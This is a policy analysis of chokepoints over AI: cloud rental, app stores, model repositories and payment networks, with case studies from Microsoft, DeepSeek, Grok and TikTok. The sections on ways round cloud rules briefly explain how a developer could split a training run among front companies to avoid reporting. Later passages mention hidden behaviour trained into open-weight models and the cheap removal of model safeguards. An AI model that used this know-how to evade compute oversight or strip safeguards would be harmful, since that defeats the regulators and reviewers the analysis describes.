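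Export law has long had a gap because it covers the shipment of chips but has generally not treated renting time on them as an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that suppliers could not lawfully ship to it in Shanghai. Rhodium Group lists foreign cloud rental among the ways Chinese AI labs make up for their shortage of chips, and warns that American policy could block this access.

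The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license this kind of access as it licenses exports. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The department's interim rule on remote access, which tightened the checks on foundry orders, is in force but still open to revision.

A ban on renting would deprive the United States of some information. Chinese developers who use an American-owned data centre leave records of their chip-hours there, and the United States would lose those records if they moved to Huawei's chips at home. That loss is probably acceptable to a government that mainly wants to slow Chinese AI, but a government that wants early warning of what Chinese labs are training has a reason to allow some rental under strict identity checks.

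### European rules on leaving

The European Union has concentrated on making it easier to switch cloud providers. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets a customer leave with at most two months' notice and normally requires the provider to complete the move within 30 days. Providers may charge no more than what the switch costs them until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped their exit fees in early 2024 for customers who leave altogether.

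The law removes a cost that was small for AI developers and moderate for most others. It does less for customers whose programs depend on one provider's tools, although it requires providers to help them move and to support open interfaces for some services. Customers who use two clouds permanently may still have to pay to send data between them.

Europe's other aim is sovereignty, which means preventing foreign governments from reading European data or cutting Europeans off from cloud services. In October 2025 the European Commission published criteria for judging how well a cloud service meets this aim, including its ownership and supply chain. It applied them to a tender worth up to €180 million over six years. Amazon's cloud business currently takes in more than that in half a day. The Commission also planned to propose a Cloud and AI Development Act in 2026, which could extend such criteria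 to other public buyers, but EU laws usually take a year or more to pass.

### Three cut-offs by Microsoft

In 2025 Microsoft withdrew services, or took part in their withdrawal, in three disputes. None involved training a frontier model, so they are better evidence of how quickly a provider can act, and who can make it act, than of how hard AI computing is to replace.

#### The International Criminal Court

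The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft e-mail account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court itself. It acknowledged that Khan had lost access after discussions with the court, but public reports don't make clear whether Microsoft or the court closed his account.

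European politicians treated the case as proof that the US government could cut off services to their institutions. Two weeks before the report, Microsoft had promised a legal challenge to any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, but it must still obey sanctions on an individual. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

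#### Nayara Energy

The EU put sanctions on Nayara, an Indian oil refiner, on 18 July 2025 because the Russian company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of it. Four days later Microsoft blocked Nayara's staff from their e-mail and Teams. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services and that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to stop them. Microsoft restored access by 30 July and said it was talking to the EU about how to keep the services running.

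An American company had thus enforced a European measure against an Indian company in India, where the measure had no legal force. Nayara's staff switched to an Indian e-mail provider in the meantime. That autumn, Indian ministers publicly promoted Zoho, an Indian supplier of office software, though new American tariffs had given them another reason to do so.

#### Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September it said it had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It left its other contracts with the Israeli military in place.

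Microsoft based this decision on its own business records and said it had not looked at the unit's files. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May, had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. The company admitted then that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines. It could make sense of its records only after journalists reported what the unit was using the technology for.

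The cut-off also did little to stop the work. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved its data within days of the August report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the unit had lost no operational capability.

#### Demand for sovereign cloud

American providers have responded to these fears with services that keep data and staff in Europe. Amazon opened one in Germany in January 2026, under a separate European company. These services protect customers against some failures and make snooping harder, but their American parent companies must still obey American law. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent.

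Some customers have bought their own machines. Rhodium Group links this partly to Anthropic's 2026 suspension of its Fable 5 model for all users, days after launch, because of an export-control order. Companies now tend to keep their most sensitive work on hardware they own, often using downloadable models, and rent access to frontier models for the hardest tasks.

### Ways round a cloud rule

#### Private clusters

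A developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider that could report on it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to own computing power, and that Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's TPUs in 2026. A cluster of 20,000 chips costs $800 million, at $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server. Renting the same cluster for 60 days costs about $58 million, at $2 per chip per hour. Buying a cluster therefore suits a rich company that will use it for years, but it is an expensive way to hide a single training run.

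Governments can deal with this by regulating anyone who operates a large cluster, whether or not they rent it out. Large clusters are hard to hide from a government that looks for them, but those in countries whose governments don't want to look are a much harder problem.

#### Training over several sites

Developers have usually trained each large model in one place because the chips exchange so much data. Suppose two sites train copies of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. One full exchange is 16 trillion bits, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits a second. If the sites had to make this exchange after every 10-second training step, they would spend most of their time waiting.

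In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 16-second exchange happens only once every 5,000 seconds. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,700 of 10²⁶, so it does not show that a frontier model could be trained the same way over ordinary connections.

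For a regulator, the number of providers matters more than the number of sites. If one company owns all the sites a developer uses, its billing records still show the developer's total use. If a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five companies, each records only 2 × 10²⁵ and none has to report it. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form so that a regulator can add up one customer's use across all of them. This depends on reliable identity checks, because a developer using five front companies would look like five small customers.

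#### Falling compute needs

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today. It assumes a 90-day run on H100 chips that operate at 40 per cent of their top speed and rent for $2 an hour each.

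| | Operations | Chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 32,500 | $140 million |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | $23 million |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | $3.9 million |

Only a few dozen companies could run the first of these jobs, while thousands could afford the last. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ operations would also let more capable models through each year. After two years, a model just below it would be as capable as one that needs 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations today. The rate of improvement is uncertain, and an earlier estimate from Epoch AI was closer to threefold a year. Even at that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years.

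Training-compute thresholds have already begun to miss models they are meant to catch. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A regulator would have learned nothing about those models from a rule that covered only training runs above that figure.

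The usual reply is that frontier work still needs enormous clusters, because the leading companies use what they save to run more experiments and build better models. Kaplan himself called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch's figures for Google imply a world total equivalent to around 20 million H100s, which puts OpenAI's share at 2 or 3 million, at least 60 times the number in the first row of the table. Most of that share went to research and serving users, and any single training run used only part of it.

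Both arguments can be right, because they concern different developers. A government can probably keep track of the few largest developers for years if it sets the threshold on a customer's total use instead of on each run. It will have much more trouble noticing a smaller company that reproduces the frontier of two years earlier on 900 rented chips.

### The six questions applied to cloud computing

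1. The value of a cloud service to one customer depends only slightly on what others choose. A perfect copy of Amazon's cloud would win customers at once.

2. Large AI developers use several providers already. Ordinary companies find this harder when they have built their software on one provider's tools, and the EU's limits on fees solve only part of the problem.

3. One customer can leave alone. Governments can also order their ministries to move together, though few have done so on a large scale.

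4. A cluster big enough for a frontier training run costs around a billion dollars and takes a year or two to build, and a rival to Amazon would cost hundreds of billions. Most customers don't need either, because other providers already exist. China's shortage of chips makes substitution slower there. Rules that depend on the size of a training run weaken every year as algorithms improve.

5. A provider can refuse service immediately and knows how much computing power each account uses. It does not know what the work is for, and a false identity may hide who is doing it.

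6. The United States has authority over Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. It also reaches foreign neoclouds, such as London-based Nscale, through their Nvidia chips. The countries that host data centres control the buildings and the electricity, and the Nayara case suggests that European sanctions can influence an American provider outside Europe. China commands Alibaba and its domestic rivals.

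## App stores and model repositories

A cloud provider knows which company rents its chips, but usually not who uses that company's AI model. Many of those users reach the model through a phone app, and outside China nearly every phone gets its apps from Apple's App Store or Google Play. If these stores remove an AI product, it becomes less convenient, though most products still work in a browser. Developers who want their own copy of a model download it from a repository such as Hugging Face. A repository has much less power than an app store because it cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

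### Why developers need both stores

Google's Android runs on about 70% of the world's phones and Apple's iOS on nearly all the rest. Most people carry one phone and use the store that came with it, so a developer who wants to reach everyone has to offer their app in both stores. Economists who study two-sided markets call this a competitive bottleneck, and it gives each store control over access to its own users.

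A third app store would need either a third kind of phone or a way onto existing ones. Microsoft tried to establish a third kind of phone but gave up in 2017. Joe Belfiore, a Microsoft executive, explained that the company had paid developers and even written apps for them, but too few people owned Windows phones for most companies to develop for. Epic Games tried to reach existing phones without Google's store. Android allows sideloading, which means installing an app from outside the store, and in 2018 Epic offered the Android version of Fortnite only from its own website. It gave in and joined Google Play in 2020, complaining that Android's repeated security warnings put off players. A new chatbot would presumably find it even harder to stay outside the store than one of the world's most popular games did.

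### How an app gets onto a phone and comes off it

On an iPhone, an app normally goes through four stages:

1. The developer proves its identity to Apple and pays $99 a year. Apple issues a certificate, which lets the developer sign apps with a secret key.
2. The developer signs the app and uploads it. Apple's software scans it for malware, and a reviewer tries it out and compares it with Apple's rules.
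3. If the app passes, Apple adds its own signature and lists the app in the countries that the developer chose.
4. The phone checks the signature and refuses to run an app that Apple has not authorised.

Android has traditionally been looser at the last stage, accepting a signature from any key and using it only to check that an update comes from the same developer as the original app.

A store can reject an update, hide an app in one country or close the developer's account everywhere. Copies already on phones normally keep working, but they get no more updates and gradually become incompatible with newer phone software. Apple and Google can also disable installed copies remotely, a power they have mostly reserved for malware.

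Apple's app reviewers have little time for each submission. Apple said it reviewed about 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected 1.9 million, and in a 2021 trial it said it had about 500 reviewers. If it still has that many, each reviewer handles about 67 submissions a working day, or one every seven minutes. AI apps are especially hard to judge this quickly, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers. The reviewer sees only the answers to a few test prompts, and the developer can change the model the next day without submitting anything.

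### What happened when governments turned to the stores

| App | Who asked | What happened in the stores | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Italy, January 2025 | Data protection authority | The app disappeared from both | Website, installed copies |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, February 2025 | Privacy regulator | New downloads stopped for ten weeks | Website, installed copies |
| DeepSeek, Germany, June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Both still offered it in August | Everything |
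| TikTok, United States, January 2025 | Congress | Both removed it for almost four weeks | Website and installed copies, after a brief shutdown |
| Grok, United States, January 2026 | Three senators | Apple rejected an update, but both kept the app | Everything |
| "Nudify" apps, United States, July 2026 | San Francisco's city attorney | Apple removed three of the eight named | Websites that do the same |

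#### DeepSeek

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores within a day or so, and the authority then ordered the company to stop processing the data. In South Korea, DeepSeek agreed with the regulator to suspend downloads while it fixed its handling of personal data, and the app returned in April with a new privacy policy. The Korean case is stronger evidence that regulators can use app stores, because a company that had little fear of Korean fines changed its conduct to get new Korean users.

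Germany had less success getting DeepSeek's app removed. In May 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app or send data to China lawfully, and DeepSeek did neither. Kamp then reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). She turned to the stores because she could not have enforced a fine in China (Matussek, *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*). Google replied that it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not answered by August (Pulse-Z, *Berlin pushes back*).

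The companies could do this because an Article 16 notice requires a platform to consider a complaint but not to act on it. In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, the law professor Theodore Christakis argues that a regulator in Kamp's position should use Article 9 instead. An Article 9 order is binding, and the company can appeal it. He also doubts that DeepSeek broke the rule Kamp cited, because EU guidelines do not count data that a foreign company collects directly from users as a "transfer". If he is right, Google had a defensible reason to refuse.

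#### TikTok

A 2024 US law required app stores to stop offering TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American business by 19 January 2025. After that date, a store would owe up to $5,000 for each user who downloaded or updated the app through it. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the fine could in theory have reached $850 billion.

The law set the same penalty for companies that hosted TikTok's data, so it affected the browser version as well as the app. TikTok shut down its American service on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed the app. The service returned the next day, after Donald Trump promised not to enforce the law, but Apple and Google did not restore the app until 13 February, after they had received written assurances from the attorney general. In the meantime, TikTok invited Android users to download the app from its website,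 an option iPhone users did not have. ByteDance moved the American business into a joint venture in January 2026 and kept just under 20 per cent of it.

#### Grok and apps that undress people

In January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, were producing sexual images of real women and children on a large scale. Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their app stores, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). X had restricted the image tools for free users but not for paying ones. The senators contrasted the stores' inaction with their quick removal of ICEBlock, an app people used to report the location of immigration agents (AppleInsider's *Senators tell Apple to remove X, Grok from App Store*).

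Apple had already acted against Grok without the senators' knowledge. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter in which Apple told them it had rejected an update to Grok and warned xAI that it might remove the app. Apple later approved another version. An app store can therefore negotiate how an AI product behaves as well as decide whether to offer it. But these negotiations were private, so outsiders could not judge whether Apple had asked for enough. Virginia and Oregon have since taken the dispute to court, suing xAI's owner, SpaceX, in November.

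Smaller apps that make fake nude pictures are a more persistent problem. In July San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, told Apple to remove eight of them and Google to remove five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). California law lets victims sue companies that help create such images. Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026).

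Apple tightened its guidelines in October to ban apps that disguise sexual deepfake tools as ordinary photo editing. Within weeks, Wired reported on a network of more than 400 AI apps that could make sexual deepfakes, and Apple removed 19 apps that had hidden such tools from its reviewers, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Journalists and campaigners seem to find these apps more reliably than Apple's seven-minute review does.

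Campaigners think money explains the slow response. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026), of the advocacy group UltraViolet, cites an estimate that the two companies made $3.9 billion from nudify apps. The estimate includes Grok, which has many other uses, so income from fake nudes alone must be much smaller. Sherman's stronger point is that Apple's rules already prohibited these apps before October.

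### Europe opens the iPhone part of the way

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let other companies run app stores on European iPhones. Apple complied but charged developers who accepted its new terms €0.50 a year for each installation above the first million. The developer of a free app with five million European users would have owed €2 million a year, whatever the app earned.

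In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere (Xinhua, *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction*, 2026). Apple lost a court challenge to the EU's app store rules in July 2026 (Euronews, *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules*, 2026). In August 2026, it announced new EU terms that replaced the charge for each installation and took effect on 1 October (Apple, 2026).

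| Where users get the app | How they pay | Apple's standard commission | Reduced commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
| App Store | Another system inside the app | 20% | 10% |
| App Store | Link to a website | 15% | 10% |
| Rival store or website | Any | 5% | 5% |

Suppose a rival store charges 10 per cent and card processing costs 3 per cent. A developer who pays Apple's standard rate would keep 82 per cent of each sale in the rival store, compared with 74 per cent in the App Store, and would gain by leaving the App Store if just over 90 per cent of its sales moved with it. A developer on the reduced rate keeps 85 per cent in the App Store and would lose money by leaving even if every customer followed. Most developers would therefore do best to add a rival store and stay in the App Store.

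Apple also still checks every app in rival stores for malware and basic function, a process it calls Notarization. In 2025, it let the rival store AltStore PAL carry a pornography app that Apple's own store would have refused, though it objected publicly. Later that year, Apple withdrew its approval from iTorrent, a file-sharing app in the same store, citing sanctions rules. So a government could probably still use Apple to enforce sanctions across all European iPhones, but a content rule such as the ban on nudify apps depends on what each store accepts. Some developers think the Commission settled for too little. *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA* (Tsai, 2026) quotes one who complains that Apple still has "ultimate control over app developers' dealings with users".

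American courts have concentrated on payments. In April 2025 a federal judge found that Apple had defied her order to let apps link to outside payment pages, and barred it from taking any commission on purchases made through those links. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but allowed Apple to charge some commission. These rulings reduce what Apple earns from the App Store but barely affect its power to remove an app, because American iPhone owners still have no other general app store.

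### Google's checks on Android developers

Google, by contrast, is adding restrictions. Since 30 September 2026, Android phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have checked whether an app's developer has registered an identity with Google, even if the app comes from a participating rival store, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). The rules will apply worldwide from January 2027. Installing an app from an unregistered developer will take several extra steps and a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*).

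Until now, a developer whom Google expelled from its store could still offer the same app on a website. Under the new rules, Google can also refuse to register the developer, and then only people willing to wait a day will be able to install the app. The delay should hinder scammers who talk victims through an installation by phone. Registration will also give Google a list of the people behind most Android apps, which courts and police can demand to see.

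Users can still install unregistered apps after a 24-hour wait, so the campaign Keep Android Open overstates the rules when it claims that Google will block every unregistered app "with no opt-out". But few people will wait a day to try an unfamiliar app, and Google could lengthen the wait later. The rules apply only to phones that Google has certified, so they don't affect phones sold in China without Google's apps.

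### China's many Android stores

Google Play has never been available to ordinary Android users in mainland China. Android's basic code is free to copy, so phone makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo put it on their phones and added their own app stores. Tencent and others opened more. This split from Google Play succeeded because the phone makers also decided which store came with each phone, and because most Chinese users wanted Chinese apps.

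In May 2019 the United States barred Google from supplying apps for new Huawei phones. The research firm Canalys estimated that Huawei shipped 66 per cent more phones in China in the third quarter of 2019 than a year earlier. Its sales fell sharply abroad, where buyers expected Google Maps and YouTube. Patriotic buying helped in China, and a later ban on chips deepened the fall elsewhere, but losing Google mattered far less to customers who had never used its store.

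China's app stores remain powerful despite their number, because most phone owners use the one that came with their phone. Each store is therefore a bottleneck for developers trying to reach its users, and several took half of the revenue from games when Apple and Google took 30 per cent. The developers of some popular games, including Genshin Impact in 2020, bypassed the Huawei and Xiaomi stores by offering direct downloads.

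The Chinese government can regulate a dozen app stores about as well as two, because it has authority over all of them. Since 2023, Chinese stores have been allowed to carry only apps that developers have registered with the government. Apple also follows Chinese rules in its Chinese store. It removed more than 100 apps there in summer 2023, shortly before new rules for generative AI took effect, and told developers that they needed a licence.

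### What a model repository does

An open-weight model is a set of files. The largest contain the weights, the numbers that the developer set in training, and a smaller one describes how to arrange them. Hugging Face, a company based in New York, stores more than two million models. Anyone can upload a model, and developers can download one with a single command, often without an account. Alibaba runs a similar repository, ModelScope. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so Chinese developers use ModelScope or mirrors (sites that host copies of Hugging Face's files).

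A mirror of a model repository, like a rival DNS root, is cheap, and users can reach it by changing one setting. But a model from a mirror works just as well if only one person uses the mirror, whereas a name in a rival root is useless until other people adopt that root. Hugging Face is convenient because everyone's tools use it by default, but it is not a single coordination point like the DNS root.

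A repository can delete a model's page or require users to identify themselves before they download, but neither step affects existing copies. In 2023, for example, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the files on a file-sharing network with no central operator. Meta sent removal requests to websites that hosted copies, but the model continued to circulate.

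A model removed from one repository may simply reappear on another. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, partly under pressure from payment companies, and by July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. A repository can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but retraining the model slightly, or just saving it in a different format, changes the fingerprint.

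#### What it takes to run one

Anyone who downloads a large model still needs enough memory to hold it. Each weight normally takes 16 bits, but engineers can round it to 8 or 4 bits with a modest loss of quality.

| Number of weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A laptop |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | One AI chip with 80 GB of memory |
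| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Seven such chips |

Renting a server with eight such chips costs about $16 an hour, or roughly $11,500 a month, at the price used earlier of $2 per chip per hour. A company, a university or a criminal gang can afford that, so controls on chips cannot keep one of these models from a group that only needs to run a few copies.

### American firms on Chinese models

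In November 2026 two US House committees published the findings of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, signed the findings. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one that was part of a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

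A service handling 80,000 exchanges a day averages less than one a second, so even a job this visible to customers needs little hardware. Because no one pays for the models, the US government would learn little about who uses them from sales figures or financial sanctions.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares US companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models to their use of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models could also take years and cost billions. Their own evidence suggests removal would be easier, since DoorDash estimated it would take months and there is no physical equipment to replace. Beijing also cannot switch off a copy on an American server. It could restrict future versions, which it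 has reportedly considered, or a developer could have trained hidden behaviour into the current ones. The risk of hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss, because companies rename and adapt models, and their customers may not know which model they are running.

The chairmen recommend banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating a standard list of the AI models inside a product. These measures put the duty on organisations that use the models rather than on repositories. That seems right, because these organisations have contracts and auditors, though the measures would not stop a user who ignores the law.

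#### Downloads and the gap to closed models

Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found in November 2025 that Chinese developers accounted for 17 per cent of the past year's downloads of new open models, just ahead of American developers at under 16 per cent. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because a company's servers may download the same model thousands of times, while Airbnb can serve millions of people from one copy. The counts also exclude copies downloaded from mirrors.

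Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it put the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 at seven months. The House committee now says that a comfortable six-month lead no longer exists in areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 that model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The gap in this example is only slightly under six months. The more important change is that Mythos Preview went only to selected users, while Zhipu released its model to everyone, and anyone can remove that model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

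### Whom a removal stops

People who favour action through the stores usually think of ordinary users, such as a teenager who might make a fake nude of a classmate if an app offered it for a few dollars. Sceptics think of a hacker or a foreign government that will get the software anyway. Much of their disagreement comes from how many people it takes to cause the harm each side has in mind.

Suppose removing a product deters nine in ten of the people who would have misused it. If 10,000 people would have made abusive images, 9,000 of them no longer do. But if 20 groups would each have attacked a bank, the chance that at least one still goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The removal prevents most of the image abuse but hardly reduces the risk of an attack. The real contrast is even greater, because a capable group is much less likely than a teenager to give up when an app disappears.

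South Korea suspended DeepSeek's app in 2025, which led to a better privacy policy for Korean users. In autumn 2026, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committee cites. The suspension was not meant to prevent such an attack, and no app store could have prevented it.

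### The six questions applied to app stores

1. The value of a store to phone owners depends heavily on which developers use it, and developers go where the owners are. A perfect copy of the App Store's software would attract few people until it had the apps.

2. Developers multi-home easily, but most phone owners use one store. A browser is a very good gateway for chatbots, whose models run on servers anyway, and a worse one for apps that need the phone's own functions.

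3. Even a famous developer finds it hard to leave Google Play alone. Phone makers can move all their customers by changing the store that comes with the phone, as they did in China.

4. Store software is cheap, but a new phone system with enough apps may be out of reach at any price. The stores' hold on ordinary users will probably last for years, though Europe is loosening Apple's control over content.

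5. A store can refuse an app and usually knows its developer. It cannot see most of what people ask an AI model on the developer's server, or control the same product's website.

6. The United States governs Apple and Google, and other governments can order removals from their own national stores. A binding law works much better than a request, as Berlin discovered. China governs its domestic stores directly.

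### The six questions applied to model repositories

1. A downloaded model is useful to one person whatever others do. Popular models do attract more tools and advice, which gives the largest repository a mild advantage.

2. Multi-homing is almost effortless. Developers publish the same files in several places, and users can download from any of them.

3. One user can leave alone, in minutes.

4. A mirror costs little more than storage and bandwidth. A repository's leverage over a published model therefore lasts only until someone else has a copy, which for a popular model is almost immediately.

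5. A repository can delete files and record who downloads them, if it requires accounts. It sees nothing of what people do with a model afterwards.

6. US law reaches Hugging Face, and China controls ModelScope. No government controls a file-sharing network or the copies on private disks, so a rule about open-weight models has to apply before release, or to the companies and data centres that run them.

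## Card networks and bank messaging

The payment companies that pressed Civitai to ban models of real people can also press other AI businesses. A company that sells an AI service to the public usually needs to accept cards, and outside China most cards run on Visa or Mastercard. Banks that pay each other across borders mostly use one messaging service, SWIFT, and often pay in dollars. Network effects keep users on these systems, but most purchases are domestic, so a government can move its own country's payments to a national system, though it has much less success with payments abroad.

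### What happens when someone pays by card

A card payment involves the cardholder, the bank that issued the card (the issuer), the shop, the shop's bank (the acquirer) and the network that connects the two banks. Many online shops also use a processor, such as Stripe, to reach an acquirer.

1. The shop sends the card number and the amount to its acquirer.
2. The network passes the request to the issuer.
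3. The issuer checks the account and approves or declines the payment within seconds.
4. Over the next day or two, the issuer pays the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer pays the shop.

On a $100 purchase, the issuer might keep $1.80, the network 15 cents and the acquirer 35 cents, which leaves the shop $97.70. The network takes the smallest fee but writes the rules. It has no contract with most shops, so it requires the acquirers to enforce the rules.

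Rule 5.12.7 of Mastercard's June 2025 rulebook (Mastercard, 2025) bars any sale that is illegal or that, in Mastercard's sole discretion, "may damage the goodwill of the Corporation". If an acquirer breaks the rule, Mastercard can fine it $200,000 for each shop involved. The fine falls to $2,500 a day if the acquirer proves that the sales began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice. Mastercard can also put the shop on MATCH, a list that acquirers check before taking on a new shop.

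Acquirers therefore have good reason to be cautious. If a shop sells $5 million a year by card and its acquirer keeps 0.35 per cent, the acquirer earns $17,500 a year. One fine would exceed eleven years of that income, so the acquirer should drop the shop if it sees a 9 per cent chance of a fine in the coming year.

### Why accepting both networks does not protect a shop

Few shops can refuse the main card brands, because cardholders and shops on a card network need each other. The US Justice Department said in a 2024 lawsuit that Visa handled more than 60 per cent of American debit payments. American shops have fought Visa and Mastercard over fees in court for two decades but have kept taking their cards. A judge approved a settlement in June 2026, and retail lobbyists attacked it within hours, according to *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants* (Adams,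 2026).

Most shops accept more than one card network, and many shoppers carry cards from more than one. This protects a shop against one network's prices better than against its content rules. Suppose half of a website's customers carry both Visa and Mastercard, 30 per cent carry only Visa and 20 per cent only Mastercard. If the site loses Mastercard alone, it can still serve 80 per cent of them. But the same acquirer usually handles both brands, and it may close the whole account if it fears a Mastercard fine.

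For the same reason, the Credit Card Competition Act, a bill before Congress, would probably do little for a shop that has lost its acquirer. The bill would require large banks' cards to work on at least two networks, and the White House was still urging Congress to pass it in October, according to PYMNTS's *White House Urges Congress to Pass Credit Card Competition Act* (2026).

### SWIFT sends messages and other banks move the money

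SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries standard messages between more than 11,000 financial institutions. It holds no customers' money. If a Brazilian importer owes a Thai exporter $100,000, the payment might go as follows:

1. The importer's bank sends a SWIFT message to a bank in New York where it keeps a dollar account.
2. The New York bank deducts $100,000 from that account and pays a second New York bank, where the Thai bank has an account. It may use CHIPS, a private clearing system, or Fedwire, which the US central bank runs.
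3. The Thai bank sees the money arrive in its New York account and credits the exporter.

The two foreign banks could exchange the same instructions by fax or through another messaging service. They would find it much harder to replace the New York accounts, which the US government can order American banks to close. Dollar clearing is therefore a separate chokepoint, and it reaches further than SWIFT. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, although European law had allowed much of that business.

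### The WikiLeaks blockade

WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables in late November 2010. Within about ten days PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling its donations, under pressure from American politicians. No court had convicted the group of anything, and in January 2011 the US Treasury said it lacked the evidence to impose sanctions.

WikiLeaks said in October 2011 that monthly donations had fallen from more than €100,000 to between €6,000 and €7,000. These are its own figures, and donations would probably have dropped anyway as news coverage of the cables faded, but hardly by 93 per cent. The group temporarily suspended publication to raise money and began taking Bitcoin. Its one successful appeal came through its payment agent, DataCell, which sued the Icelandic acquirer Valitor for breach of contract. In April 2013, more than two years into the blockade, Iceland's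 supreme court ordered Valitor to reopen the account.

### Russia's cards at home and abroad

In March 2014 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks because of US sanctions over Crimea. Russia then created a national processor, and from 2015 every domestic card payment had to go through it, whatever the brand on the card. The processor launched its own brand, Mir, in December 2015, and the state later required public employees and pensioners to receive their pay and pensions on Mir cards.

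When Visa and Mastercard left Russia in March 2022, Russians noticed little change in their local shops. Their existing Visa and Mastercard cards kept working because the national processor had handled domestic payments since 2015, so the networks had already lost their leverage inside the country. Mir's share of domestic card payments rose from about a quarter in 2021 to more than half in 2023.

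Russian Visa and Mastercard cards stopped working abroad, and Mir, Russia's domestic card network, could not replace them. Several Turkish banks had accepted Mir cards from Russian tourists, but they stopped in September 2022 after the US Treasury warned foreign banks about new agreements with Mir's operator. Banks in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan stopped accepting the cards after the United States sanctioned the operator in February 2024.

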